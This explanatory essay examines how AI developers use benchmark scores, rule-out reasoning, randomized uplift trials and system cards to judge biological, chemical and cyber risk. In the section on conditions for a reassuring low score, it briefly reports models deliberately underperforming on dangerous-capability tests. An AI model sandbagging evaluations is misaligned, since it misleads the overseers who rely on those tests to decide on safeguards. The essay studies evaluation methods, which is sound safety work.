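Safety teams, like buyers, compare models' scores. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how member AI developers test for dangerous capabilities. Their least resource-intensive method, the relative capability assessment, compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can treat it as safe too.

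This argument depends only on the order of the two models, so a fault that affects both equally barely weakens it. The developer still has to prompt both models the same way and check for leaked questions. A comparison can also miss a new kind of ability. A model that could interpret what a novice is doing at the lab bench might deserve thorough testing even if its exam scores were unimpressive.

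Small score differences can't support such an argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) results from an old and a new version of the testing software. Claude Mythos 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 59% to 55% on the new version but lost by 56% to 59% on the old one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

Trends in benchmark scores can help developers decide when to examine a model more closely. Some developers run benchmarks during training and investigate if scores jump well above the trend. An unexpectedly low score can also prompt an investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be holding back.

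A trend in test scores can warn of a dangerous ability only if some harmless ability improves well before it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that the two could appear together, for example if one improvement in training produced both. A steady trend is therefore only weak evidence that the next model will lack the dangerous ability.

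Comparing each model only with the previous one can also miss a large total rise. If a developer accepts a rise of three points at every release, six releases add 18 points without triggering a review. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Developers can avoid it by comparing every new model with the same earlier model, or by deciding in advance how large a total rise will trigger fuller testing.

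### The logic of ruling out a danger

Rule-out use means treating a low score as evidence that a model lacks a capability, without treating a high score as proof that the model has it. Doctors use some blood tests this way, such as the test for D-dimer, a substance left over when blood clots break down. A low level makes a dangerous clot unlikely, but many people without a dangerous clot have a high level.

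The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose 10% of new models could give an amateur serious help with a weapon. A test's sensitivity is the share of these dangerous models that score high, here 98%. Its specificity is the share of harmless models that score low, here 50%. Out of 1,000 models:

| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Harmless | 450 | 450 | 900 |
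| Total | 548 | 452 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. Only two of the 452 models with low scores are dangerous, so a low score reduces the probability of danger from 10% to about 0.4%. A high score raises it only to about 18%, because 98 of the 548 models with high scores are dangerous.

The same calculation in odds shows why the two results differ so much:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

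The likelihood ratio of a test result is the rate at which dangerous models get that result divided by the rate at which harmless models do. For a high score it is 0.98/0.50, or 1.96, which almost doubles the odds that a model is dangerous. For a low score it is 0.02/0.50, or 0.04, which divides those odds by 25.

What a developer should do also depends on the stakes. If safeguards would prevent the harm completely, they are worth their cost when:

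probability of danger × cost of the harm > cost of the safeguards

At an 18% chance of harm, safeguards are worthwhile if the harm would cost at least 5.6 times as much as they do. A high score can therefore justify precautions even though the model is probably harmless. At 0.4%, the harm would have to cost about 226 times as much. A deadly epidemic could easily cost that much more than a chatbot filter, so a low score doesn't by itself justify removing every safeguard.

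A test must produce very few false alarms to establish that a danger exists. If the specificity in the example were 99% instead of 50%, a high score would raise the probability of danger to about 92%. A direct demonstration comes closest to this standard because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that completes a task has conclusively shown that it can do at least that much. For example, an evaluator can let a model attack a test computer and see whether it breaks in. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so the evidence for that danger remains indirect.

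### Three conditions for a reassuring low score

The conclusion from a low score depends heavily on the example's 98% sensitivity. Measuring a real test's sensitivity would require a collection of models known to be dangerous, so evaluators have to argue that it is high by showing that three conditions hold.

The first is that the harm requires the tested ability. The Frontier Model Forum calls tests built on this idea "bottleneck assessments." Experts identify a barrier that stops most people from causing the harm, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and evaluators test whether the model removes it. But the experts may choose the wrong barrier. A model that is bad at thinking of new biological threats could still help someone carry out a known one. An attacker could also combine two models, one that is good at generating ideas and one that is better at the details.

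Testers must also do enough to elicit the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. In the illustrative example, if weak elicitation lowered the test's sensitivity from 98% to 60%, a low score would reduce the chance of danger only from 10% to 8%.

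The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version of the model with reduced safety restrictions, because attackers may find ways around them. It also recommends leaving a margin for better techniques and giving results an expiry date. A model that fails a test at launch may pass six months later with tools built since then.

Finally, the model must be trying to do well. A refusal can look like ignorance, and a model could also do badly on purpose, as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did when researchers got them to fail tests of dangerous capabilities. Further training on the task may bring out a hidden ability, but only where people can supply examples of success. An earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic tested without safeguards still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions much.

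Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no evaluation can set an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody can show that elicitation was the best possible. They are right that a low score isn't proof, but a release decision needs only a low enough probability of harm. They accept that evaluators could in principle provide useful assurance about misuse by people if they were better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a well-funded government. Evaluators lose most of their advantage if anyone can download the model, because attackers can then repeat the evaluators' work and keep trying for years.

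### What changed when models passed the experts

In biology, developers used expert performance as the threshold. They reasoned that if a novice using a model still performs far below a specialist on key technical tasks, lack of expertise remains a barrier. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. While models themselves scored below experts, a quick benchmark could give developers some reassurance.

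In a February 2026 post for METR, Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, argues that benchmarks alone can no longer do this job because models now beat experts on most of them. Suppose that, in the illustrative example, 95% of harmless models also score high, so specificity falls to 5%. A high score would then raise the probability of danger only from 10% to 10.3%. A low score would still be informative, but fewer than one model in 20 would get one.

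Scoring above the expert baseline doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Active Site chose models for their high biology scores but found no significant effect on novices' success in the laboratory.

Harder questions would bring scores down again, but low scores would not necessarily be reassuring. If a new test contained only problems that defeat most virologists, a model could fail it and still know everything a novice needs to cause harm, because the harm would not require an ability that most virologists lack. The difficulty of a test for rule-out use has to match the abilities that harm would require, and experts had already set the bar at about the level they thought mattered.

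### Regular trials to check the cheaper tests

Righetti proposes running randomized trials alongside the cheaper tests that developers already run on each model, to check what those tests' results mean. The trials would be separate from model releases, about twice a year at first and more often later, because a trial takes too long to fit into a normal release schedule. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, and four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

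For example, suppose a trial finds that models scoring 45% on the VCT give novices little help. If the next model scores 47%, its developer could reasonably assume that little has changed. If it scores 70%, the developer would need to be more cautious until the next trial. If scores rose while trials kept finding no benefit, developers would learn that the test measures something novices can't use.

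The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti gives estimates of $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so a trial costs about as much as a leading biology benchmark. Researchers can reuse benchmarks on new models at little cost, but Righetti points out that models now beat most benchmarks within months, after which the benchmarks are much less useful for ruling out danger.

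Staff are a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work. At that pace, a new trial every six months would need at least three such teams working at once, though Righetti expects later trials to be quicker.

The plan would also produce evidence slowly. Two trials a year would give only ten results in five years, and small trials give imprecise results. Righetti notes that once researchers have recruited participants, giving them another model is easy. But if participants can choose among several models, the trial measures the effect of the whole set. Measuring each model separately would require more groups and more people.

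Righetti limits the proposal to releases that are meaningfully reversible. If a trial finds a problem after a company has released a model through its own service, the company can tighten the safeguards. Anthropic, for example, offers the same model as Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, and as Mythos 5.2, for approved organisations. Operating at a higher risk for a few months may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the possible harm is too great or the next trial is too far away.

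Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. This is a serious gap in the plan, because some downloadable models already score more than twice as high as experts on text-only virology questions. Developers of downloadable models would need the trial before release.

Static scores can also help a company decide when to start building safeguards. That work takes months, so Righetti wants companies to start before a trial shows an urgent need. A rising score is good enough evidence to start, even if it would be poor evidence for blocking a release. Using safeguards early also gives a company time to reduce false alarms, which stop scientists from getting legitimate help.

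### What trials leave open

Trials have their own problems, which Paskov and colleagues explored by interviewing 16 people who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems that arise mainly inside those companies.

A model can change during a study. One interviewee's team designed a cybersecurity experiment around publicly available models. One of those models later began to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If everyone in a study gets the update at once, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some participants get it, the comparison becomes unreliable. Developers could prevent both problems by giving researchers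 a fixed version for the length of the study.

Users change too. Someone who has never used a chatbot may get little from it today and much more after six months of practice. One interviewee distinguished between how well people can use a model now and how well they will use it over the next few years. A trial measures the first, but a release decision often depends on the second.

Researchers also can't recruit terrorists for these trials, so they recruit students or professionals, who have different motives and resources. A study usually covers only one route to a harmful result, and finding no benefit there doesn't rule out a benefit on another route. The same kinds of gap weaken conclusions from static tests, but a trial has fewer of them because it measures what people do.

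Trials are also hard to repeat with a new model, since researchers have to recruit new people. By then the comparison group may have changed, because ordinary software increasingly includes AI.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for such studies. Its most useful tool for readers is a template for stating a result. The claim should name the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison group and the period. Claims such as "AI can't help amateurs make viruses" and "benchmarks are useless" don't fit the template because they omit most of these details. For the Active Site trial, the claim would be roughly that, among novices working for eight weeks in mid-2025, those with access to AI models were 0.79 times as likely to complete three laboratory tasks as those with the internet alone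 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Another guideline asks for a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before researchers make a new claim about AI's effects. This standard is harder to apply to safety. It reduces false discoveries, but by the usual formula a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If developers treated anything short of the standard as "no uplift", they would miss more real dangers. The guidelines reduce this risk by asking researchers to report effect sizes with intervals and to grade the strength of the evidence. Their designers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

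### How developers combine the evidence

The Frontier Model Forum describes three levels of testing. Relative assessments take days and are often enough for models well behind the leading ones. Bottleneck assessments take from a few days to a couple of weeks and may add attacks by expert testers or controlled trials. Threat simulations are the most realistic. In these, people carry out a safe version of a large part of an attack, with and without the model. Because simulations are resource-intensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every release. Righetti later proposed a similar approach.

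Even a simulation can mislead, because researchers often remove obstacles that a real attacker would face by supplying the laboratory and materials, as in the Active Site trial.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon's researchers and their partners, illustrates why developers need more than one level. People with little relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which experts graded without knowing who had used a model. In all four domains, some plans written with a model's help got ratings equivalent to expert instruction. But when the researchers compared plans made with and without the model, they confirmed a material benefit only for radiological threats.

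If Amazon had treated expert-level instruction as proof of danger, it would have raised an alarm in three domains where the comparison did not confirm the danger. This doesn't prove that those domains are safe, and the study tested only planning on paper. Gupta and colleagues also let one group revise its own plans with the model on a second day, to measure how much the model helped people improve an existing plan. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra day to think.

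#### Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, far above the experts' average. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic concludes that the model's abilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. It isn't fully confident either way, so it applies the matching safeguards as a precaution. This is a sensible use of a high score, because Anthropic adds protection without claiming that the score proves a danger.

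Anthropic was also cautious about a low score. In another automated test, the model had to design DNA that would get past the checks run by companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses, well below the level Anthropic had set for even low concern. But the automatic grader can reject designs that would work and accept ones that would not. Anthropic no longer trusts the test to show whether the designs would work, and plans to retire it.

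For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on human judgement. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, and no expert has yet rated any of its models as equal to a world-leading specialist. In a separate exercise, five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Teams with a specialist did slightly better than teams with a general biologist, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it, so the exercise couldn't measure how much the model helped. People can also be wrong about this, as programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

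Anthropic decided that the model falls short of CB-2 because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. A fixed set of questions would probably not reveal most of these faults.

Judgements like this are hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the next model, Mythos 5.2, also falls short of CB-2, but asked what result would have met the threshold. Graders in a similar exercise estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Without a limit set in advance, each increase can look modest. Setting one would help, as long as it came from a measure of what people achieve. The experts' average on the VCT was also set in advance as a limit, and passing it did not settle the question.

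#### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) compares the model's biology scores with expert thresholds and counts refusals as correct answers. This method suits scores used to rule out an ability, because refusals can't cause a low score. On the tacit knowledge test, the model passed the threshold only when refusals were counted as correct, so the result can't rule out that ability.

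OpenAI takes the same kind of precaution with weaker models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including the smallest and cheapest, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which calls for extra safeguards.

Test results can also support a decision to treat a dangerous capability as possible. Before Astra's release, a few days of internal tests showed large gains in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* explains that these results, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities. A randomized trial could not have produced an answer in a few days.

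At launch, OpenAI made the stronger claim in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra meets the Critical threshold. This means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. Correct answers to fixed questions would only weakly support that claim, since an evaluator would need to see the model do this. OpenAI had planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers at first, a decision it could revise as more evidence came in.
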